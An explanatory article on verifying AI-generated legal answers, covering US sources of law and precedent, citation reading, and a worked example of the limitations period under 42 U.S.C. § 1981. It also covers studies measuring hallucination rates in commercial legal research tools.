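# Checking an AI's legal claims against statutes and case law

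## What a legal answer rests on

A legal answer states what the law requires, allows or forbids in a situation and gives the sources that support it. Lawyers and judges write such answers, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, for law firms, businesses and people who have no lawyer. Readers can check an answer against its sources. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tenant may withhold rent, for example, can follow each citation to a statute or court decision and compare the text with the answer.

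A model can cite a real statute, quote it accurately and still give the wrong answer, because another statute makes an exception or a court later read the same words more narrowly. To catch such errors, a checker has to know what sources of law exist, which prevails when they conflict, and how the courts rank.

### The kinds of law and their rank

A primary source is a text that is itself law, and it is called an authority for a legal statement when someone cites it in support. The United States has four kinds of primary source. *Sources of American Law*, a law-school textbook (Steenken and Brooks, 2017), starts with constitutions, which set up the government and give every other source its validity. Legislatures pass statutes. Executive agencies issue regulations, which fill in the detail of a statute and have legal force only because a statute gave the agency power to write them. Courts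 decide disputes and explain the results in written opinions, which count as law because later courts follow them.

A constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute over a regulation. Guides differ on where court decisions rank. Steenken and Brooks put them third and call regulations the weakest source, while 7Sage's *Legal Writing 1.2*, a commercial course for law students, puts regulations directly after statutes. The difference matters little, because a decision gets most of its authority from the text that the court was interpreting. Congress can amend a federal statute if it dislikes the Supreme Court's reading of it, but only a constitutional amendment or a later change of mind by the Court will undo the Court's reading of the Constitution. A checker does best to treat a statute and the decisions interpreting it as one unit, because legislatures write in broad terms and courts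 often have to settle whether the words cover a particular set of facts.

Some decisions rest on common law, the rules that courts have made through their own opinions, rather than on enacted text. Much of property law and tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) is still common law, so an answer in those fields may not need to cite a statute.

Secondary sources, such as treatises (scholarly books on one legal field), legal encyclopedias and law-review articles, explain the law but are not law themselves. No court has to follow them, as Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide* points out, though some carry more weight than others. They are often the quickest way to find the law, but if an answer cites only a law firm's blog post, the checker still has to find the statute or decision the post relies on.

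### Federal law, state law and the courts

The federal and state governments both make law for every place in an American state. Congress can legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists, which include bankruptcy, copyright and commerce between the states, and the states keep a general power over the rest. The federal government and the 50 states have 51 sets of law, and Steenken and Brooks add those of the District of Columbia, the federal territories and the American Indian tribes. These sets overlap. Robbery is ordinarily a state crime, but robbing a bank is also a federal crime because the federal government insures banks. An answer about a bank robbery in Kentucky that cited only Kentucky's robbery statute would rely on real, current law but omit the federal charge.

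When federal and state law conflict, federal law wins under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this preemption. Constitution Annotated's *Article VI* (2022), part of the official commentary on the Constitution, describes several forms of it. Congress may displace state law expressly, in the text of a statute. It may also do so by implication, when it regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Preemption does not change the wording of the state statute, which can still look valid in the state's code.

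Each government also has its own courts. Cases begin in a trial court, which hears the evidence and applies the law to it. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, which mainly looks for legal mistakes. According to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*, the federal system has 94 trial courts, called District Courts, 13 Courts of Appeals, and, above them, the Supreme Court, which can usually decline to hear a case. Most of the Courts of Appeals cover a group of states called a circuit. State systems are similar, but their court names can be misleading. New York's main trial court, for example, is called the "Supreme Court." A state's highest court has the final word on that state's law, and the U.S. Supreme Court has the final word on federal law.

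A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must or may follow. Lower courts follow higher ones, but Steenken and Brooks explain that a decision is binding only if it applies the same jurisdiction's law as the new case and comes from a court to which the new case could be appealed. For example, cases from a federal trial court in eastern Kentucky go on appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit and then to the U.S. Supreme Court, so those two courts' decisions bind the trial court on questions of federal law. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, does not bind it, even though the Ninth Circuit also ranks above trial courts. If the Kentucky judge has to apply Kentucky law, which happens often in federal court, the Kentucky Supreme Court's interpretation of that law binds her.

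The federal Courts of Appeals normally sit in panels of three judges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's description of the federal courts, once a panel has published an opinion on an issue, no later panel can overrule it. A later panel can only suggest that the court reconsider the question en banc, that is, with its full bench. Steenken and Brooks class a court's own earlier decisions as only persuasive, though of the strongest sort, which is too loose for these courts. Some decisions also bind trial courts in a different circuit. The Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia) split off from the Fifth on October 1, 1981, and Fifth Circuit decisions from before that date still bind the Eleventh's trial courts. A checker who went by the circuit number alone would wrongly dismiss them. It is also harder to tell which rule applies when courts conflict, or when no majority agreed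 on the reasons for a decision.

### What binds, and for how long

Only part of a binding decision is binding. That part, called the *holding*, is the outcome together with the legal rulings the court needed to reach it. Lower courts must follow the holding when the same point comes up again.

A *dictum* (plural dicta) is a remark that the court did not need for its decision, such as a comment on facts that were not before it. It does not bind later courts, though they may find it convincing. The distinction between holding and dictum is hard to apply, even though it is easy to state. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* makes this point using *Andrew v. White*, a Supreme Court opinion of January 2025. Lower courts do not always try hard to draw the distinction. Kozel notes in *The Scope of Precedent* that the lower federal courts regularly follow the Supreme Court's broad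 pronouncements, which the classic distinction cannot explain.

A court must follow *binding authority*, such as a statute of its own jurisdiction or a holding of a court above it. It may follow *persuasive authority*, such as a decision from another state, if it finds the reasoning convincing.

An authority is *good law* on a point if no court has reversed or overruled it on that point and no legislature has repealed or replaced it. A decision can stop being good law on one point and remain good law on another.

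A *citator* is an index that lists the later sources citing an authority and labels how each one treated it, for example "followed", "criticized" or "overruled". American lawyers mostly use two commercial ones, Shepard's on the Lexis database and KeyCite on Westlaw, and the labels in both are sometimes wrong.

Precedent has less formal weight in civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe and Latin America. Their main source of law is a code enacted by the legislature, and a single earlier decision does not usually bind a court. Article 5 of the French Civil Code even forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. In practice, however, lower courts in France and Germany generally follow a settled line of high-court decisions, if only because a higher court would otherwise reverse them. A German statute also makes the decisions of the Federal Constitutional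 Court binding on all other courts. Someone checking a legal claim in these countries therefore needs both the article of the code and the high court's interpretation of it. Louisiana, whose law derives from the French system, shares this tradition.

### Reading a citation

A citation ties a proposition, meaning a single legal statement, to the authority that is meant to support it. American lawyers write citations in a compressed code, and Martin (2013), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, gives as an example a decision about a yacht club, which reads as follows without the "Inc." after each party's name:

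*Kootenai Envtl. Alliance v. Panhandle Yacht Club*, 671 P.2d 1085, 1092 (Idaho 1983)

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| *Kootenai … v. Panhandle …* | The case name: the opposing parties, in abbreviated form |
| 671 | The volume of the reporter |
| P.2d | The reporter, a published series of decisions; here the *Pacific Reporter*, second series |
| 1085 | The page on which the decision begins |
| 1092 | The pincite: the exact page said to support the proposition |
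| Idaho | The court; a state's name alone means its highest court |
| 1983 | The year of the decision |

The abbreviation for an intermediate court has extra letters, so "Kan. Ct. App." is the Kansas Court of Appeals and "Kan." is the Kansas Supreme Court. A citation doesn't need the court's name if the reporter already identifies the court. In "490 U.S. 730 (1989)", "U.S." stands for the *United States Reports*, which print only U.S. Supreme Court decisions. Several states now number their decisions and paragraphs themselves, as in "2000 WI 80, ¶ 19", the nineteenth paragraph of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's eightieth numbered decision of 2000. Anyone can check such a reference in any copy of the decision. A Westlaw number such as "2010 WL 177220" is less convenient for a reader without a subscription, and Martin recommends adding the docket number, which the court assigned to the case.

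The pincite is especially important because opinions are long and deal with several issues. Martin compares a citation without one to directions that name the city but leave out the street address.

Martin explains that when a citation carries no further note, lawyers also assume that a clear holding of the court's majority supports the proposition, that nothing later in the same case affects the decision's authority, and that the court did not mark the opinion as unpublished, a label many courts use for routine rulings with little or no value as precedent. The citation must state any exception. For example, Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), so a lawyer who quotes his dissent must add "(Rehnquist, C.J., dissenting)". Without those words, a reader would mistake the losing side's view for the law, even though the case is real and the quotation is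 exact.

In the statute citation "42 U.S.C. § 405(c)(2)(C)(ii)", 42 is the title, one of the large subject divisions of the United States Code, and 405 is the section. The letters and numerals in brackets identify smaller and smaller subdivisions of that section, down to a single clause. The Code is arranged by topic. Congress passes a law as one document, and the editors then divide it and file the parts by subject, so provisions enacted together can end up far apart.

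Statutes change far more often than constitutions do, and readers assume that an undated citation refers to the version in force at the time of writing. Martin gives the example of section 13100 of the California Probate Code, which the legislature amended in 2011. To cite the older wording, a writer has to add "(2010) (prior to 2011 amendment)". If an answer gave the 2010 text but cited only the section number, the citation would be correctly formed, but the answer would misstate the current law wherever the amendment mattered.

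### How a language model writes a legal answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights. When a model answers a legal question without looking anything up, it generates the answer from those weights and the wording of the question. It will probably get the name, volume and page right for a famous case, which appears in the training text thousands of times. For an obscure trial-court ruling, the weights may hold only fragments, but the model can still produce a name, volume and page in the proper order. The result is a fabricated citation, meaning a citation to an authority that does not exist. The weights also don't reflect amendments or overrulings made after training ended.

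Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model answers. The system turns the user's question into a query and runs it against a collection of documents, such as a database of statutes and decisions. It ranks the passages it finds by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, then copies the top-ranked ones into the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer and attaches references to those passages. Many current systems repeat this process several times, using the results of one search to form the next query.

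Retrieval makes fabricated citations rarer and gives the checker a document to open, but it does not remove errors. The search can miss the controlling authority, particularly if it uses different words from the query. A passage taken from a long opinion may come from a dissent, or from the judge's summary of an argument she went on to reject. The model also still writes its answer by prediction, and nothing in that process forces each sentence to match the passage cited beside it.

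Correct citation form and a confident tone are weak evidence that an AI's legal claim is sound. Martin remarks that lawyers who cite carefully think less of the craft of those who do not. That inference was somewhat reasonable for human writers, because a person who got the abbreviations and the pincite right had probably had the decision in front of them. A language model gets the form right whether or not the decision exists, because legal citations are extremely regular. Its confident tone comes from the style of the opinions and briefs in its training text. A link beside a sentence is somewhat better evidence, since it may show that the system fetched a real document, but the checker has to read the document to learn whether it supports the sentence.

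## Why reading the cited statute may not settle the question

Suppose an employer in Pennsylvania dismisses a worker because of her race, and three years later she asks an AI system whether she can still sue under 42 U.S.C. § 1981, a federal civil rights statute. The system answers that she is too late because § 1981 has no time limit of its own, so federal courts borrow Pennsylvania's two-year limit for personal injury suits, as the Supreme Court held in *Goodman v. Lukens Steel Co.*, 482 U.S. 656 (1987). The statute and the case both exist, and the answer describes them correctly. But its conclusion is wrong, because she has four years to sue and still has one left.

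### The two sources behind the answer

Section 1981 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code has three short subsections. Subsection (a) gives everyone in the country the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. Subsection (b) defines that phrase to include the "termination of contracts", which covers dismissal from a job. Subsection (c) protects these rights against private parties as well as state officials. Neither the subsections nor the editors' notes underneath give a deadline for suing, which lawyers call a statute of limitations. A checker who reads the whole entry therefore cannot tell whether two years is the right deadline to borrow.

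The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Goodman v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1987) also supports the answer. Employees of a Pennsylvania steel company had sued the company and their unions for race discrimination in 1973. The trial court applied the six-year deadline that Pennsylvania then had for contract claims. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, instead applied the two-year deadline for personal injury claims. When the employees argued that § 1981 is mainly about contracts, the Supreme Court replied that the section also protects the right to sue, to testify and to have the equal benefit of the laws, and that racial discrimination injures the individual person. It therefore found the personal injury deadline the closest match. The Court had already chosen that deadline for § 1983, a neighboring statute used against state officials.

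The facts also fit, because the trial judge in *Goodman* had found that the company discriminated when it discharged employees during their probationary period. The AI's answer therefore rests on a Supreme Court decision about the same statute, the same state and partly the same kind of wrong. A checker who compared the answer with *Goodman* line by line would approve it.

### How dismissals came to have four years

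Two years after *Goodman*, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the reach of § 1981 in *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989). Brenda Patterson, a Black woman who had worked for the credit union for ten years, alleged that it had harassed her, refused to promote her and then discharged her because of her race. Five of the nine justices held that the right to "make" a contract covers only its formation, and that the right to "enforce" one covers only access to the courts and similar procedures, so neither right covered harassment of a current employee.

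The Court did not rule on Patterson's discharge, because a jury had already rejected that claim. But discharge also happens after the contract is formed, and the Court later treated it as clear that the old § 1981 did not cover it. Under that version, the Pennsylvania worker would have had no § 1981 claim at all, which would have been worse than missing a deadline.

Congress then passed two Acts that together changed the result. On December 1, 1990, it enacted a general time limit for federal claims, now 28 U.S.C. § 1658(a). Unless another law provides otherwise, plaintiffs have four years to file any civil action "arising under an Act of Congress enacted after" that date. The section does not name § 1981, and the core of § 1981 dates from 1866, so a reader could easily assume that the four-year limit does not apply to it.

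The Civil Rights Act of 1991, enacted on November 21 of that year, added subsections (b) and (c) to § 1981. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, one purpose of the Act was to respond to recent Supreme Court decisions by expanding civil rights statutes. Workers dismissed because of their race after that date had a claim under § 1981. The deadline for suing was unclear because the claim depended on both an 1866 Act and the 1991 Act.

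Madhat Zubi's case shows how open the question was. AT&T dismissed him in New Jersey on September 28, 1995, and he sued on July 30, 1998, two years and ten months later. Judge Stapleton (2000), in *Madhat Zubi v. AT&T Corp*, wrote for the Third Circuit that courts had read § 1658 in three ways, all of them plausible on the text:

- Four years apply only to claims that the 1991 Act created, such as dismissal.
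- Four years apply to every § 1981 claim that arises after the 1991 Act.
- The state period applies to every § 1981 claim, because the 1991 Act only amended an older statute.

The majority chose the last reading because it expected that reading to cause the fewest disputes over how to apply it. New Jersey's personal injury period was also two years, so Zubi lost. One judge dissented and thought the plain meaning settled the matter. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits agreed with the majority, while the Sixth and Tenth held that a new claim gets four years even if Congress created it by amending an old statute.

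The Supreme Court resolved the conflict on May 3, 2004. Black former employees of a Chicago printing company had sued over a hostile work environment, dismissals and refused transfers, and the company argued that they had sued too late under Illinois's two-year limit. In *Jones v. R. R. Donnelley & Sons Co.*, Justice Stevens (2004, reproduced on FindLaw) wrote for a unanimous Court that "arising under" was ambiguous, so the justices had to consider why Congress had passed § 1658. Congress had wanted to end litigation over which state limitations period to borrow. Stevens reasoned that § 1658 would rarely apply under the Third Circuit's reading, because Congress routinely creates new rights by amending old statutes. He added that a four-year limit would not upset anyone's settled expectations about a claim that did not exist before 1990.

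Under the resulting test, a plaintiff has four years to sue if a law enacted after December 1, 1990, made the claim possible. Dismissal claims meet this test because the 1991 Act made them possible. The table shows how each of these changes affects a suit filed in Pennsylvania three years after a dismissal.

| Date | What changed | Result of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | *Goodman* borrows the state's two years | Too late |
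| June 1989 | *Patterson* limits § 1981 to making contracts and enforcing them by legal process | No § 1981 claim |
| December 1990 | Congress enacts the four-year rule | Still no § 1981 claim |
| November 1991 | Congress extends § 1981 to dismissals | A claim, but an uncertain deadline |
| July 2000 | *Zubi* applies the state period in the Third Circuit | Too late |
| May 2004 | *Jones* applies four years | In time |

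Congress did not change § 1981 or the sentence that contains the four-year rule between *Zubi* and *Jones*. The AI's answer would have been correct in Pennsylvania in April 2004 and wrong a month later, though a checker would have read the same statutory text both times.

### Claims that still have two years

*Jones* left the borrowed periods in place for claims that people could already have brought under the old § 1981. To find the deadline today, a lawyer therefore has to read *Patterson*, even though Congress overturned its result in 1991. In Pennsylvania, the deadline is still two years for claims covered by the old wording as the U.S. Supreme Court read it in *Patterson*. These include claims over a refusal to hire someone, a job offered only on discriminatory terms, or a refused promotion to a post that would have amounted to "a new and distinct relation" with the employer. They also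 include claims over interference with someone's attempt to enforce a contract through legal process, which can include a procedure outside the courts.

The Third Circuit's *Ke v. Association of Pennsylvania State College & University Faculties* (2011) shows how close the two kinds of claim can be. Zhaojin David Ke, a professor at a Pennsylvania university, filed a grievance after the university denied him tenure. His union told him in February and April 2007 that it would not take the grievance to arbitration. He sued in February 2010, alleging that the union had refused because he is Chinese. Ke relied on the four-year rule, but the court held that he could have brought his claim under the old § 1981, so Pennsylvania's two-year limit applied and his suit was too late.

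Like the worker in the example, Ke sued in Pennsylvania under § 1981 about three years after the event, and he lost. If an AI system cited his case for its two-year answer, the decision would not support that answer for a dismissal, even though it is seven years newer than *Jones* and cites *Jones*. The decision is also unpublished, so it has little weight as precedent.

The deadline to sue also depends on which statute the worker sues under. In *Michael Owens v. PA Minority Business Development Authority* (2023), the Third Circuit applied a two-year deadline to a race discrimination claim under § 1983. It added in a footnote that the deadline for a § 1981 claim is two or four years, depending on whether the old version of § 1981 covered the claim. The court did not need to decide which applied, because Owens had missed even the four-year deadline.

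As a result, a rejected applicant in Pennsylvania has half as long to sue as a dismissed employee. Stapleton had warned in *Zubi* that this reading would give people suing under the same statute different deadlines. In a state whose borrowed period is longer than four years, the dismissed employee would have less time than the applicant.

*Goodman* is therefore still good law for some § 1981 claims but not others. A 2006 law-review article, which vLex lists among works citing Stevens's opinion, describes *Goodman* as "superseded in part by statute". An answer that simply called *Goodman* overruled would also be wrong, and could lead a rejected applicant to wait too long to sue.

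### How a statute misleads when read alone

The missing deadline is not the only gap in Section 1981 that courts have filled. The text also doesn't specify whether an employer violates it by using a rule that unintentionally disadvantages one race. Courts require proof that the discrimination was intentional, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Goodman*. An AI could quote § 1981 perfectly and still mislead a worker about what she had to prove if it told her that statistics alone would win her case.

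Courts also give words a narrower meaning than an ordinary reader would. Someone reading "make and enforce contracts" in 1990 might well have thought it protected a worker against racist treatment on the job, but after *Patterson* it did not. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids "every" contract in restraint of trade, but courts have long read this to mean only unreasonable restraints.

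Courts can also read a statute broadly. Before 1991, § 1981 had no express provision binding private parties, but the Supreme Court held that it bound them in *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), a case about private schools that refused to admit Black children. In *Patterson*, the Court acknowledged that there had been a strong case for the opposite reading but refused to overrule *Runyon*. It explained that precedents about statutes deserve special respect because Congress can change the statute if it disagrees. A court's reading of a statute may therefore last for decades even if later judges doubt it.

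A statute sometimes remains in the code after a court has held it unconstitutional. Section 21.06 of the Texas Penal Code makes sex between two people of the same sex a misdemeanor. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the section violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of liberty without due process of law. Texas cannot convict anyone under the section, but it is still in the code because only the legislature can repeal a statute. The Texas legislature had not repealed it when the 2025 regular session ended.

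The state's online code prints a note about *Lawrence* with the section. But a person copying the section's wording, or a retrieval system dividing the code into passages, can omit the note. If an AI system then quoted the section to tell a user that this conduct was a crime in Texas, the quotation would match the current code exactly. The text could also still matter, because Texas would not have to pass the statute again if the Supreme Court overruled *Lawrence*.

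Another statute can also override a rule without mentioning it. Section 1658 does not mention § 1981 or *Goodman*, yet it replaced the two-year period for dismissals. The overriding statute may be in a different title of the code, as § 1658 is, or in a field that specialists regard as separate. Encarnacion (2025), in *Section 1981 as Contract Law*, points out that § 1981 governs nearly every phase of every contract, while the standard treatises and casebooks on contract law usually ignore it. Suppose a business asks whether it may end a supply contract that either side can cancel for any reason. An answer based only on those books might be an unqualified yes, but the correct answer is no if the business wants to cancel because of the supplier's race. Statutes also affect each other through definitions, cross-references and implied repeal.

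### Confirming a source and confirming the law

A checker can confirm from one document that *Goodman* borrowed Pennsylvania's two-year period, provided the copy is reliable. Copies can differ. FindLaw's text of *Jones* gives November 26, 1994, as the date the employees sued, while vLex's gives November 25, 1996. A better copy of the same text will resolve a discrepancy like this.

"The deadline is two years" means that some authority sets a two-year deadline and that no other authority now in force changes it for these facts. Reading *Goodman* confirms only the first part. Supporting the second requires searching for other statutes and decisions that might apply.

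Legal philosophers call conclusions of this kind *defeasible*, meaning that a new premise can overturn them even though all the earlier premises remain true. In mathematics, by contrast, a theorem that follows from three axioms still follows when someone adds a fourth. In the § 1981 example, it remains true that the section has no time limit and that the Supreme Court borrowed a two-year limit in 1987, but the conclusion that the limit is two years fails once the checker adds § 1658, the 1991 Act and *Jones*.

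Refuting a legal answer is therefore much easier than confirming one. *Jones* is enough to show that the two-year answer is wrong for a dismissal, but not that four years is right today, because Congress or the Court could have changed the rule since 2004. The footnote in *Michael Owens v. PA Minority Business Development Authority* is good evidence that neither had done so by 2023, since the Third Circuit was still applying the *Jones* test. The checker has to search again for any later change.

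Software that compares each sentence of an answer with the passage cited beside it has the same limit. It would pass the two-year answer, because the answer's statements about § 1981 and *Goodman* match their sources. The error is in inferring the worker's deadline from those statements, and neither source contains the information needed to detect it.

### When the text is enough

A skeptic could object that most legal questions are very different from this one. Legislatures write statutes for people to follow, courts start with the wording, and officials and businesses rely on the plain text every day without looking up a case. If every answer required a search of the whole law, checking one would be impractical.

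Sometimes the statute's text is enough to check a claim. In the U.S. Code, section 1658(b) requires a private claim for securities fraud to begin within two years of the discovery of the facts or five years of the violation, whichever comes first. If an AI system told an investor that the outer limit was six years, a checker could reject the answer from the text alone.

Reading the statute can also correct an answer that relies too heavily on cases. Suppose an AI system cited *Patterson* for the claim that § 1981 does not cover harassment or dismissal at work. Congress has since amended the statute, and the current subsection (b) contradicts that claim. The Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981’s Contract Clause* (2023) also points to the statute's express text on private discrimination, a question that depended on *Runyon* before 1991. On both questions, the current code alone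 is a better guide than the older cases alone.

The text is usually enough to show that an answer misquotes or misdescribes a provision. It is often enough when the provision answers the question in specific terms, such as a number, a fee or a list of who must file a form, especially if the legislature wrote those terms recently. It is much less reliable for broad words, for anything the text leaves out, and for provisions that restrict constitutional rights. Even a precise number may depend on a vaguer word beside it. Section 1658(a) sets a deadline of four years after the claim "accrues", but doesn't define that word. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), the Supreme Court counted the time limit from the day a college told a professor it had denied him tenure, rather than the day his job ended. A worker who counted from her last day could miss the deadline by months.

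The skeptic's argument also depends on how often the plain text is right, but a checker has to deal with one provision at a time, and its wording doesn't show whether courts have narrowed it. Dates sometimes suggest that a decision is out of date. The AI's answer relied on *Goodman*, which is from 1987, and the notes under § 1981 record an amendment in 1991, so the decision was about an older version of the statute. A checker who noticed that would have a reason to keep looking, though those notes would not have led her to § 1658.

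## Splitting the answer into claims and knowing which errors to expect

The first step of a check is to list separately each proposition the answer depends on, including the unstated ones. For example, the AI system said the dismissed worker had two years to sue and cited *Goodman*. That answer depends on *Goodman* still applying to dismissals, which the system never stated and most readers would assume without noticing.

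### Rewriting the answer as single propositions

Suppose the system's full answer was this:

> Section 1981 covers your dismissal. The statute has no deadline of its own, so federal courts borrow the state's deadline for personal injury suits. *Goodman v. Lukens Steel Co.*, 482 U.S. 656 (1987). In Pennsylvania that is two years. You lost your job three years ago, so you are too late to sue.

The checker splits each sentence into claims that could be true or false independently. The second sentence has two, one about the wording of § 1981 and one about how courts fill the gap, so she needs a different source for each. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so she rewrites "That is two years" as "Pennsylvania's deadline for personal injury suits is two years."

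For each proposition she notes the authority that the system cited, the jurisdiction whose law is at issue and the date on which the proposition has to be true. She also notes what kind of claim it is, because that determines how to check it:

- If the claim is about what a text says, she reads the text.
- If it is about what a court held, she reads the decision.
- If it is that an authority is still law, she looks for later decisions and amendments.
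- If it applies the law to the facts, she compares the rule with what the worker told the system.
- If it is that nothing else matters, she searches for law that the answer does not mention.

| | Proposition | Kind | Authority cited | Law and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | § 1981 covers dismissal because of race | Text | § 1981 | Federal, day of dismissal |
| 2 | § 1981 contains no deadline | Text | § 1981 | Federal, today |
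| 3 | The Supreme Court borrowed the state's personal injury deadline for § 1981 claims | Holding | *Goodman* | Federal, 1987 |
| 4 | Pennsylvania's personal injury deadline is two years | Text | None | Pennsylvania, today |
| 5 | *Goodman* still governs dismissal claims | Still law | None | Federal, today |
| 6 | The worker's time began to run three years ago | Application | None | Federal, her facts |
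| 7 | No other statute or decision gives her longer | Nothing else matters | None | Federal and Pennsylvania, today |

The checker finds rows 5 and 7 by asking what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. Row 5 is easy to miss because the system wrote "federal courts borrow" in the present tense, which combines a 1987 holding with a claim about the law today. The system only half stated row 6. It counted from the day the worker lost her job, but courts may count from the day her employer told her of the decision.

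Details are easy to lose when rewriting an answer as propositions, so the checker has to keep words such as "usually" and record who is speaking, since a party's argument is not a court's holding. If the system cites three cases for one sentence, the checker needs three rows, because one case may support the sentence while the others do not.

The user's question can also contain a false claim. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked a commercial research tool a trial question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. Any assumption in the question that the answer relies on therefore needs its own row.

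### Which propositions to check first

To find which propositions the conclusion depends on, the checker supposes each one is false and asks whether the conclusion would still hold. If § 1981 did not cover dismissals, the worker still could not sue under it, so row 1 can wait. The conclusion fails if row 5 or row 7 is false, and it may fail if any other row except row 1 is. Longer answers usually have more rows like row 1, such as background on why Congress passed the statute, and a checker short of time can leave those until last. But anyone who files the answer in court has to check every citation, because judges punish false ones whether or not they affect the result.

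Checking starts with the propositions that matter and have no citation. Row 4 takes a few minutes to check against Pennsylvania's code. Rows 5 and 7 take much longer, and both are false in this example.

A missing citation can be a warning that a claim rests on bad law. Magesh and colleagues found numerous instances of Westlaw's AI tool stating a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. In one answer about the powers of courts, the tool gave the general rule with a proper citation, then added an exception with none. The exception came from a Missouri appeals decision that the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that issue. The researchers suspected that the tool generated its text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's citator had marked as bad law.

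### How researchers classify the errors

People often call a language model's false statements *hallucinations*, but they use the word in different senses. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its research tool. According to Magesh and colleagues, that was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents, a standard that a tool could also meet by linking to the same famous case in every answer.

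*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh et al., 2024) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. A model may contradict its input, for instance by misdescribing an opinion that the user asked it to summarize. It may depart from its training text, which can be useful to a lawyer who wants a new argument. Or it may get facts about the world wrong, which in law means misstating the law. Misstatements of law matter most to someone checking a legal answer, but conflicts with the input also matter in tools that use retrieval.

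Magesh and colleagues test whether an answer is correct, meaning true and relevant, and whether it is grounded, meaning that its key propositions cite sources that support them. An answer that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right. The same answer would still be correct, but it would be *misgrounded* if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and *ungrounded* if it cited nothing. The researchers count false answers and misgrounded ones as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

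A checker needs both tests because a source can seem to support a false claim. LexisNexis's tool answered a question about abortion law by relying on a real case that no court had overturned. But that case described the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022).

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a more detailed list of five error types, based on errors in real court filings. The table compares this list with the two tests.

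| Error | Magesh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Incorrect or misgrounded | Non-existent citation |
| The volume and page belong to another case | Incorrect or misgrounded | Case name mismatch |
| The case is right but the page is wrong | No separate label | Incorrect pincite |
| The quoted words are not in the case | No separate label | Verbatim misquote |
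| The case is real but does not support the claim | Misgrounded | Content misrepresentation |
| The claim is true but has no citation | Incomplete | No type |
| A later court has overruled the case | Incorrect or misgrounded | No type |
| The answer is true but leaves something out | Correct | No type |

The two-year answer contains none of the five types, and it fails the correctness test only if the grader knows about the four-year rule. Neither scheme has a label for an omission that leaves the remaining statements true. For example, an answer would count as correct if it correctly told the worker she had four years but did not mention that a claim over a refusal to hire has only two.

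### How often commercial research tools were wrong

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice tests. Seventy, such as those about overturned cases, depended on a particular place or time. Thirty asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also owned by Thomson Reuters, in May. All three tools retrieve documents before answering.

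The researchers graded every answer by hand. A separate grader, who had only the written criteria, re-graded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same overall label in 85% of cases, so some of the labels are debatable.

Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and about 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Almost half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

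Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of its holding. It also reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck it down. A checker would catch each error by reading the cited decision, but not by just confirming that the decision exists.

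The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, and sources that had been overruled or came from the wrong court, place or time contributed to 38%. Westlaw's tool often retrieved documents that looked relevant, but mistakes in reasoning about them contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. So a checker who finds relevant documents under an answer cannot assume that the tool read them correctly.

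Thomson Reuters disputed the results in a statement printed in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), objecting that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into primary law, which it was not intended for. The tool draws on practice articles by the company's own lawyers, not on statutes and cases. Thomson Reuters' *AI on trial legal products and their intended use* adds that the company designed the tool to decline questions those articles don't cover.

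That explains the tool's many refusals, but not the errors in the answers it gave. In one answer, the tool wrote that people can sue the federal government over certain wrongs by its officers only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making an arrest at the time. The practice article it cited gave the opposite rule. The objection also doesn't apply to AI-Assisted Research, the product that Thomson Reuters itself recommended for the study, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

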